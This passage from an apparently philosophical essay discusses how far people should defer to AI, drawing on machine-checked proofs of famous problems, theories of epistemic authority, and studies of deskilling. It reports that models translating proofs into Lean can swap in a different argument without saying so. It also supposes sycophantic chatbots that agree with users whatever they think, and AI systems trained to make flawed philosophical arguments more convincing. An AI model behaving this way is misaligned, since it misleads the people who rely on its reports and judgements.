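Only the first condition depends mainly on judgement. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that Mathlib's statement was wrong, that chance would remain after a hundred programs had accepted the proof. But this judgement was easy. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the function has no value there, although Lean has to give it one.) An expert can check this line and the definitions it uses without opening Alpöge's library.

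The statement of the hypothesis was in Mathlib long before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project it belonged to. Sutherland also checked whether the proof could yield a claim known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If Mathlib's version had been subtly too weak, that derivation would probably have failed.

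Mathematicians believed the theorem because several programs that hardly ever accept a false proof had accepted this one. The certification did not depend on Claude's record, and nobody could have followed the argument in a day. This strongly supports the view that reliability is enough, but the reliable process was Claude together with the checkers. If Claude had announced the result without a proof, it would have been in the position of Tymoczko's Simon, and mathematicians would have had to ask how often Claude is right about such results.

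De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were about half right. People believed the proof even though nobody had explained it, simplified it or used it in other work. There was still a social process, in which dozens of people spent a weekend examining the statement and the checkers instead of the argument. The process also followed a public standard that predated the proof, and public standards are one of Longino's norms.

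It is less clear that the theorem counted as known partly because the community approved it. If Alpöge had run all the same programs alone and told nobody, he would have had nearly as good a reason to believe the theorem as he has now. Everyone else needed the community because they had no other way to rule out that he had made a mistake or cheated.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait makes sense for a proof that people must check by reading, because they can take that long to find a gap. This proof has been machine-checked, so the wait will add very little to anyone's confidence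 in the theorem, though it may give mathematicians time to learn what the proof contains.

Readers soon reported problems in a proof that a person had written and that was released the same day. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a more general claim, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. His former adviser at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been commenting on drafts for months. A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's 940-page manuscript and asked other mathematicians to check it. About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

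Mathematicians had much better reason to believe what Alpöge's library proved than what Masullo's manuscript claimed, even though the library had no readable argument. The manuscript had reasoning written for people to follow and the attention of eminent colleagues. The comparison is unfair to Masullo, who had planned another year of work and had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems.

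### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces and electromagnetism. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians also want a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that its equations define something consistent without simplifying approximations. Another Clay prize problem is to prove this and to show that the theory has a "mass gap", so that it predicts no massless particles.

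On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence, and a committee of five outside physicists assessed the proof. Mint reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the model's roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

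That admission is less damaging than it sounds. The committee was judging whether the formal statement matched the problem. Lean cannot do this, but a person can do it without understanding the proof.

But the judgement was much harder than it had been for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can state that hypothesis in one line, but saying what it means for a quantum theory to exist takes a good deal of argument. Researchers usually approximate such a theory on a grid of points and ask what happens as the grid gets finer. One way to get a limit is a compactness argument, which shows that some sequence of the approximations has a limit but not what that limit is. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some number, but knowing this is not enough to determine whether the number is 0.

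The official description of the problem, by the mathematical physicists Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, specifically excludes this weak kind of existence unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. The main objection to the committee's verdict is that the model proved this kind of existence and nothing comparable to a mass gap. If so, the model has not solved half of the prize problem, although its theorem is no less true.

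Running Lean again could not settle that disagreement, which is about whether this is the theorem people wanted. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which is consistent with either side. A reader can be as confident of the formal theorem as of any other that Lean has checked. But she can be no more confident that it answers Jaffe and Witten's question than she is in the people who compared the two, so it matters that physicists made the comparison and that other people could criticise them.

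For some weeks other people could not check the proof properly. The committee at first withheld everything, explaining that its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and creates an illusion of progress. The committee published the Lean code with its assessment in November. After further criticism it also released the written proof, about a month after OpenAI's announcement, and defended the delay as a duty to check an important claim before distributing it.

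That duty would be easier to accept if OpenAI had not already announced the result. Lean had checked the logic, so the claim that most needed outside criticism was that the formal statement matched the problem, and the delay kept people from criticising it because they couldn't see the statement. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof, so by then there was little point in keeping the original text secret.

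### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed that the Lean version does not confirm the written one, although most readers would assume it does.

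Bastounis and colleagues begin with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a bad proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which equals −1 rather than 1 at *x* = 0, and asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was fine.

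A model that translates a proof into Lean typically revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument, and nothing in the procedure makes it report the change.

The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar case, in a lemma about an operation that undoes a certain kind of derivative. To control the first *m* derivatives of the result, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. Both arguments split the function into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper, the contributions shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, where |*k*| is the frequency of the wave. In two dimensions the total is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with an exponent of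 4, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

This difference is probably harmless for the main theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound in her own work would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked.

The second mismatch is larger and is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper bounds an integral using one quantity, while the Lean version uses two and proves its bound differently, so neither bound can easily replace the other.

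Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Scientific American wrote in September that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is true of the theorem, but a reader could easily think it also applies to the paper.

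Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method could make such translations faithful. A translator has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and they show that this is harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. This rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. They found this slow, but when they directed GPT-6 Astra Ultra to each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in about three minutes.

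This case is awkward for the view that authority comes from shown reasoning. OpenAI showed reasoning that experts can follow with enough effort, but the certainty about the theorem comes from the Lean proof, a different argument that hardly anyone has read. Koskinen's worry about simple models built to explain opaque ones applies here too. The written proof may well be correct, but until people have checked it, it deserves only the confidence they would give any other long proof from the same source, and the Lean certificate adds little to that confidence.

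### Certainty without understanding

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's release, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count such a proof as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for him if nobody could read it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said he would check the formal statement and run the proof through several kernels. If the kernels agreed, he would call it a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and researchers could then take it apart piece by piece. The two may disagree only about the word "proof". Ellenberg could accept that the theorem is true, which is what de Moura wants to know, and still want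 to see why.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he does mathematics to understand, so he would not be satisfied with a long output from an AI and would ask how it had solved the problem. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, he points out that journals consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only whether it is correct. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting.

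Terence Tao gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians have been sure of for decades but still can't explain in a conceptually clear way. He expected a beautiful proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had connected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him as saying that this is part of why mathematicians prize the problem.

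They had also widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so a bare certificate added little to what they already believed. But hundreds or perhaps thousands of papers prove results on the assumption that the hypothesis holds. Those results no longer depend on an assumption, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use it in this way.

The complaint extends beyond length. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes an AI proof in the field of its author, a computer scientist. The problem concerns players who can share quantum resources, and how quickly their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen showed that it falls at least at a certain slow rate, and he had always meant to return to prove that it falls exponentially. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI system proved this, starting from where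 his paper stopped.

Yuen thought he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach, what else the techniques could prove, or what people can learn from the result about quantum information. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT these questions, which did not help much. He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

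Yuen's case separates being sure of a theorem from being able to build on it, which the view based on shown reasoning tends to treat as one. If he checked every step, he would have the best possible reason to believe the conclusion, and a better one than the readers of Alpöge's certificate have. But he mostly wants the reasoning so that he can prove the next theorem, and a good explanation can be very valuable to him even if it adds nothing to his confidence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought mathematicians become sure of a proof through activities such as simplifying it and using it elsewhere, but in 2026 these activities looked at least as important after everyone was sure.

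Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said people might fail to understand a proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. Alpöge's proof looked too complicated when he released it, but now looks more like a badly explained one. In *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) reports that a team of mathematicians has cut it to about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original. At a line a minute, a reader could finish it in about 160 working days.

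AI may also help to explain such proofs. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, also interviewed, expects models to become better than people at this too, and says they already patiently explain things he does not know. But a model's explanation may not match the proof that was checked. In the Navier–Stokes paper, a model's readable account and its verified code contained different arguments. Lean checks only the code, so readers have to check the explanation themselves or find someone who has.

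## How far to defer to a source that is usually right

A mathematician who doubts a step that several proof checkers have accepted will normally drop the doubt. Most sources are less reliable than that. If the patient's AI system is right about nine recordings in ten, she knows it will sometimes be wrong, and she may have her own opinion about her heart. Philosophers disagree about whether she should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict or weigh the two together.

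### Pre-emption and the track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason should replace the person's other reasons on the question. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises her view. She calls this replacement pre-emption, and adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) repeats her example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh either fact.

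Zagzebski holds that people should defer in this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer themselves. The authority need not be a person. Her examples include GPS systems, though she thinks trust between people makes authority stronger. Her view therefore applies to the patient's AI system without changes. The main alternative is the total evidence view, on which people should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons, even if the verdict usually outweighs them.

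Raz's argument for pre-emption concerns someone deciding whether to sell shares, with advice from an expert who is right more often than he is. If he makes up his own mind first and then gives the expert's view some extra weight, he will still sometimes go against the expert, and in those cases he will make mistakes at his own, higher rate. He can bring his error rate down to the expert's only by always following the expert.

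Zagzebski supports this with experiments on rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the flashes, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the patient answers 70% correctly. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, the results would be:

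| | Questions | Authority right | Patient right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66 | 63 | 63 |
| They disagree | 34 | 27 | 7 |

If the patient always follows the authority, she gets 90 answers right. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, she gets about 80. So Raz is right that she should not split the difference.

But the authority's answer is 95% likely to be right when the patient agrees with it (63 of 66) and only 79% likely when she disagrees (27 of 34). On the pre-emption view, she should be 90% confident in both cases, because her own opinion no longer counts. The track-record argument does not support this. Lackey points out that someone could follow an authority every time because its word always outweighs her other reasons, even though those reasons still count. The patient in the table would do this if she weighed everything correctly.

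The difference in confidence matters when she can do something besides accept or reject the answer. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost her £2,000, and a further test would settle the question for £300. At 90% confidence, the expected cost of a mistake is £200, so the test isn't worth buying. At 79% it is about £410, so she should buy the test whenever she and the authority disagree. Over 100 questions she would spend £10,200 on 34 tests and avoid £14,000 in mistakes, whereas if she pre-empted she would never buy a test.

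Keren makes a related objection in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, although he accepts pre-emption on other grounds. Someone with shares must sell or keep them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the patient did so whenever she disagreed with the authority, she would hold 3 false beliefs instead of 10. She would also give up 27 true ones, so this is a good policy only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good.

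Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the patient will do best by suspending judgment when the authority does. This reply works only if the authority already knows everything the patient's disagreement would reveal, because an authority that has not heard the patient's opinion cannot take it into account.

### Evidence the authority has not seen

The strongest argument for pre-emption is that the patient's opinion has no value as evidence. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater for her own reasoning, because she has good reason to think the authority has already considered her evidence and evaluated it better than she did. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares her to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them, so that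 their apparent colour, however vivid, is no longer evidence that they are red.

This can be right even with the same accuracy figures. Suppose the patient's opinion is a poor copy of the authority's, and matches it 75% of the time whether or not the authority is correct. She will still be right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). But the authority's answer is 90% likely to be right whether she agrees or not, so she should ignore her own opinion completely.

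When someone disagrees with an authority that is usually right, how much her opinion should count depends both on how often each of them is right and on whether she draws on anything the authority lacks. If she had a record of past disagreements, she could check whether the authority was right less often in those cases than in others. Without one, she can at least ask what information it had.

Some evidence that the AI system lacked should reverse its verdict. Suppose the system says that her heartbeat is harmless, and given that answer, the heartbeat is nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. She has also fainted while running, which is 20 times as common in people with the dangerous condition. If the system did not have this information, the odds are now 9 to 20, and the chance that her heartbeat is harmless is about 31%. If the system had already taken the fainting into account,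 adjusting the odds for it would count it twice. Constantin and Grundmann's argument does not apply to evidence that the authority never had, and Grundmann says explicitly that such evidence is not pre-empted.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that laypeople can usually assume an authority has considered the layperson's own reasons. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had thought about his reasons or had just always flown the other way.

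Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument about cases where the layperson and the authority agree. If someone has a good reason for a belief and then learns that an authority shares the belief, the two reasons together support it better than the authority's word alone. Yet under pre-emption, she would stop relying on her own reason. In the table, she would be 90% confident when she could be 95% confident. Dormandy's argument is convincing when the reasons are independent. If the authority's belief rests on the same reason, the gain from combining them is much smaller and may disappear.

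### Corrupt communities and outrageous advice

Lackey's main objection is that pre-emption would keep members of corrupt communities from correcting their beliefs. A woman who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders know best, because she is relying on beliefs they gave her. If she then lets the leaders' word replace her other reasons, she will also discount later evidence against them.

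Dismissing evidence against an authority can quickly make someone overconfident. Suppose a follower is 99% confident in something a leader taught her, then has seven independent experiences that are each twice as likely if he is wrong. If she weighs them, the odds that he is right fall from 99:1 to 99:128, and her confidence drops to about 44%. If she dismisses each one because he is the authority, her confidence stays at 99%.

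Jäger answers that the leaders were never authorities under definitions that require an authority to actually be in a better position. That is true, but it does not help the woman, because she believes they are authorities. The total evidence view is only a partial solution, because the community also controls much of the evidence she can weigh, but it does let her count the rest.

Lackey also asks how someone who pre-empts could reject an outrageous claim. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice sounds crazy only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, and that pre-emption forbids weighing the advice against that knowledge.

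Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, and limits pre-emption instead. He thinks an expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's field. She can still rely on other experts' opinions, logic, what she knows from other fields and her own experience of pain. He also denies that a claim should be rejected just because it sounds outrageous. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, it could sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. This is true because a circle's radius grows by the length added to its circumference divided by 2π, yet most people find it absurd.

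The rope example is a good reason not to trust one's sense of the absurd. However, a patient who knows a little medicine may have good reasons inside the expert's field, and on Grundmann's view she still could not use them if the expert had seen them too. This is especially worrying with dishonest experts, because an expert who wants to exploit people benefits when they discount their own reasons for doubt. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey argues that predatory experts are a problem even for the modified versions of pre-emption. Hexsel partially defends a narrower version in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*.

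Keren's own case for pre-emption rests on trust. Parents who trust a babysitter do not hide cameras around the house, and he thinks someone who trusts a speaker doesn't weigh all the other evidence as a precaution either. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can trust a speaker and still take some precautions. There is even less reason to give up precautions with an AI system. A babysitter who found the cameras might be hurt and leave, but the patient can check the system's answers as often as she likes without damaging any relationship.

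### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange considers applying pre-emption to AI and rejects it, because he thinks three of the standard objections become stronger.

The first concern is that authorities overlook things. Lange expects users to assume from an AI system's impressive record that it has already considered their own reasons. The second is entrenchment, because AI can shape what people read and believe without their noticing, and he says it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. The third is that a person who replaces her own reasons with an authority's verdict gets only the verdict in return. A human expert's reasoning can often be reconstructed, but a doctor who follows an opaque system may not know which features of an image mattered.

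The first objection seems weaker than Lange suggests for systems that do one task. A program that reads heart recordings receives only the recording, so a patient can be sure it has not accounted for her fainting, whereas she could only guess whether a human doctor had. A chatbot is harder to judge, but she can tell it about the fainting and see whether its answer changes, as Lange recommends. The third objection also applies less to language models, because they readily give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. The second objection seems right, particularly for a person who uses the same chatbot to get information and to check it.

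Lange proposes that an AI system's output should add to a user's reasons, not replace them. In practice, he says, users should defer unless any of four conditions holds, in which case they should withhold or reconsider deference. Grundmann's limited form of pre-emption includes a counterpart to each condition.

| Lange's condition | Counterpart in Grundmann | Who can usually detect it |
|---|---|---|
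| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Experts have no special authority outside their field | The people who tested the system |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Independent evidence that the source is unreliable or dishonest | People who compare many cases |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | The opinions of other experts | The user, if someone has measured how reliable both sources are |
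| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Evidence that the expert lacks is not pre-empted | The user |

The two accounts would therefore lead to much the same behaviour. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers, as a pre-emptionist would. Lange describes the output as one reason among others, but his rule does not mention weighing. The remaining disagreement is about confidence. A user who has only a hunch that the system is wrong, and no new evidence, meets none of the conditions. On a true total evidence view, she should still be less confident than usual if her hunches have been right often enough. Lange would do better to add this, because a drop in confidence is sometimes enough to justify a second test.

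His first three conditions also depend on other people's work. A patient can't discover from her own diagnosis that a system makes more mistakes on women's hearts, or that the hospital's equipment differs from the equipment used in testing. The fourth condition is the only one she can often detect by herself, and the one where she has most to contribute. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his requirements for deference, but thinks some thoroughly tested medical imaging systems come close.

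### Do people improve on the AI?

Lange argues that his account keeps people involved, so that they can catch an AI system's mistakes. Whether they do is a question for experiments. In the table, the patient could not have improved on the authority's 90 right answers by overruling it, because she could not tell which seven disagreements she was right about. A person can make the final answers more accurate only if she can recognise some of the cases where the AI is wrong.

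*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to ignore advice about it, which may explain the difference.

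In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75% on average. Those who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, so the AI clearly helped. The AI alone scored 90%. There was no sign that adding a doctor improved on that score, though the gap between the AI and the assisted doctors could have been due to chance.

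*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and what to do. When the language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using whatever method they normally would at home. Some of the people using models left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right condition from the ones a model had suggested.

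These participants would have done better to follow a model that had the full description, but theirs had only what they told it. The 95% figure was therefore the wrong one for them to rely on. Newer models may respond with better questions, which would help more than telling people to defer.

None of this refutes the total evidence view, which is about how people should weigh evidence, not how well they do it. But it does count against simply telling people to weigh all the evidence. Someone who tends to overrule good advice may be more accurate if she follows a simple rule, even if weighing the evidence perfectly would be better still.

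### Loss of skill

A second worry is that people who defer will lose the ability to notice mistakes. Lange thinks his account reduces this risk because experts have to stay alert for the four conditions, but he gives no data.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Still, a drop of six percentage points within months is worrying in doctors who had each done thousands of examinations.

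AI may also stop people from acquiring a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant were not clearly faster, and they averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, but it suggests that learning depends on how people use AI as well as how much.

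If doctors lost skill, a hospital's average accuracy would hardly change while the AI was working. The main effect would be to make their disagreement with the AI less informative. When a doctor who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 90% of the time, the system's answer is 79% likely to be right. If her accuracy falls to 60%, the figure rises to 86%. At 50% she is guessing, so her disagreement provides no evidence, and the total evidence view and pre-emption lead to the same advice.

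### Reflective knowledge

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, extends the worry to whole societies. Hila defines reflective knowledge as a true belief held by someone who has access to good reasons for it. Hila thinks people who lack such reasons can rationally rely on others if they keep checking how reliable their sources are and understand the reasons in the areas where they are competent themselves.

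According to Hila, language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but do not understand the justifications. Because the answers are usually right, users have less incentive to understand them. A professional who stops trying to understand becomes worse at her job, and if enough people do the same, society produces less reflective knowledge and its standards weaken. Hila therefore recommends guidelines for individual users, norms within institutions and, in some cases, legal limits.

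The premise that language models only pass on what people have already worked out looks out of date after the proofs of 2026. But this makes the worry more serious, because nobody had the reasons for those results beforehand, and people now have to recover them from a proof that a machine wrote.

Deference that is reasonable for each individual may not be good for society. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, and mathematics has not suffered, because enough people understand how it is done. A society needs some people who can follow the reasons on each subject, but it is unclear how many. The danger is that each doctor may reasonably leave this to others, because deferring gives her better diagnoses today, while having one fewer doctor who can spot a systematic error harms everyone.

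Hospitals can keep some of this skill without letting doctors overrule a better system. A hospital could ask its doctors to write down their own reading of one recording in ten before they see the system's, and order further tests when the two disagree. If the doctors are right 70% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, 1,000 such recordings would produce about 340 disagreements, which would include 70 of the system's 100 mistakes. If the doctors had lost their skill and were guessing, testing the disagreements would catch no more mistakes than testing the same number of recordings chosen at random.

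## Claims that no test settles

When doctors disagree with an AI system, further tests will usually show who was right, but no test can show whether it is wrong to eat animals. An AI system will readily answer that question, but researchers can't work out how often its moral claims are true unless they already know which moral claims are true. The system may still be reliable about ethics, if there are moral truths, but nobody could show this with a track record.

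Long-range policy advice is almost as hard to check. If a system recommends a pension reform whose effects will take 50 years to appear, people in 2076 would have to guess what would have happened without the reform, and they would have only one case to judge from. People can check some of the system's claims sooner, such as how many workers will retire next year, and a system that gets those wrong deserves less trust about the rest.

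Judgements about which research is promising are somewhat easier to check, because people can do the research and see the results. But they rarely carry out the projects they rejected, and a good idea can fail through bad luck.

### Nguyen's cognitive islands

C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) explains why it is hard to find a good adviser on some subjects. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. Most people cannot judge theoretical physics directly, but they can see that engineers use it to build things that work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field with such a test. Only experts in such a field can recognise who else is an expert in it. Ethics is a plausible example.

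Some philosophers have concluded that people who need expert advice on such a subject cannot find it. Nguyen thinks this is too pessimistic, because non-experts may still have some ability, which they can use to choose advisers. The danger is what he calls a runaway echo chamber, in which someone with poor judgement picks bad advisers who reinforce her mistakes. She then relies on those mistakes to pick more advisers.

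Suppose ten yes-or-no moral questions have right answers, and a woman chooses whichever adviser agrees with her most often. If she is right about seven, she will agree seven times with an adviser who is right about all ten and three times with one who is wrong about all ten, so she will choose the good adviser. If she is right about only three, the numbers are reversed and she will choose the bad one. She cannot tell which case she is in.

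A chatbot makes this worse if its developers trained it to please users. It may agree with her ten times out of ten, whatever she thinks, so she would prefer it to both human advisers. Choosing someone whom other experts respect does not fully solve the problem either. Aristotle defended slavery, and philosophers have treated him as an authority on ethics for most of the past two thousand years.

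Few subjects are completely beyond checking. If an AI system argues that catching fish is wrong because fish feel pain, biologists can investigate whether they do. Anyone can also check whether the system's claims contradict each other. These checks can rule out some bad moral arguments, but many incompatible moral views pass them.

### Persuasive but mistaken philosophy

Some people who write about the risks of AI worry that even a well-meaning system could persuade humanity of a mistaken philosophy. It could do this without deceiving anyone, by producing arguments that people found overwhelmingly convincing but that led to wrong conclusions. The mistake could be permanent if people then acted on those conclusions in ways they could not undo, for example by making an irreversible decision about which beings have rights.

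The worry is partly about how developers would teach an AI system philosophy. An obvious method is to have it write arguments and reward the ones that professional philosophers rate highly. Suppose half of its arguments are sound, and philosophers approve of 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones, so they approve of 60% overall. If training only makes the flaws harder to notice, and philosophers come to approve of 75% of the flawed arguments, overall approval rises to about 78%. The system then looks much better at philosophy, even though half of its arguments are still flawed.

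In mathematics, a proof assistant can reject a flawed argument however convincing it is. Some philosophical arguments can also be written as proofs, but no software can check whether a moral premise is true. Another idea is to penalise a system during training whenever it convinces people of something provably false, in the hope that it will become worse at arguing for false claims in general, but it might only learn to avoid claims that can be proved false.

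A more ambitious proposal is to work out a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and to pause AI development until people have one. AI systems could then use the theory to help people find mistakes in their thinking. Critics doubt that such a theory exists, and they expect many people to reject it if it contradicts beliefs they care about.

The best reply to the worry is that philosophers have found mistakes without any outside test. In a three-page 1963 paper, Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs were justified and true, but true only by luck. Most philosophers soon agreed that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. An AI system that is very good at building arguments should also be very good at finding counterexamples, so people could ask one system to argue for a conclusion and another to attack it.

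Suppose people accept 85% of sound arguments and 80% of flawed ones when they hear only one side. If half the arguments are sound, an argument that convinces them is only about 52% likely to be sound. If hearing the best objections lowers their acceptance to 75% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, an argument that still convinces them is about 71% likely to be sound.

The reply works if objections weaken flawed arguments much more than sound ones. Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers, as they have measured persuasion. The main disagreement is whether the result would carry over to philosophy, where nobody can measure it. Gettier's cases were effective because most philosophers reacted to them the same way. People's reactions to many moral cases vary widely, and a persuasive system might change those reactions as well as people's conclusions.

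The two sides also disagree about how easily people could recover from a mistake. A mistaken philosophy would do less harm in a society that kept revising its laws than in one that used AI to make its current values permanent. The reply seems to justify using AI in philosophy, but not acting irreversibly on the AI's conclusions.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure AI models' judgement on one of these subjects, the choice of research projects. They tested the models on proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Researchers in this field often have to guess how systems that do not exist yet will behave.

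Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer.

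The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers outside the original discussion would pick it 77% of the time.

A score based on 92 pairs can easily be ten points too high or too low, so small differences between models mean little. The comparison also favours the researchers somewhat, because they had talked to a colleague, while each model judged alone. The near-chance scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are still striking, because both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

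The models did badly partly because they applied the wrong standard. Each proposal answered a particular question, and researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well it did so. The models often focused on that anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 judged correctly 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, so it must have done very badly on the 18 that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

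### Agreeing with experts who disagree

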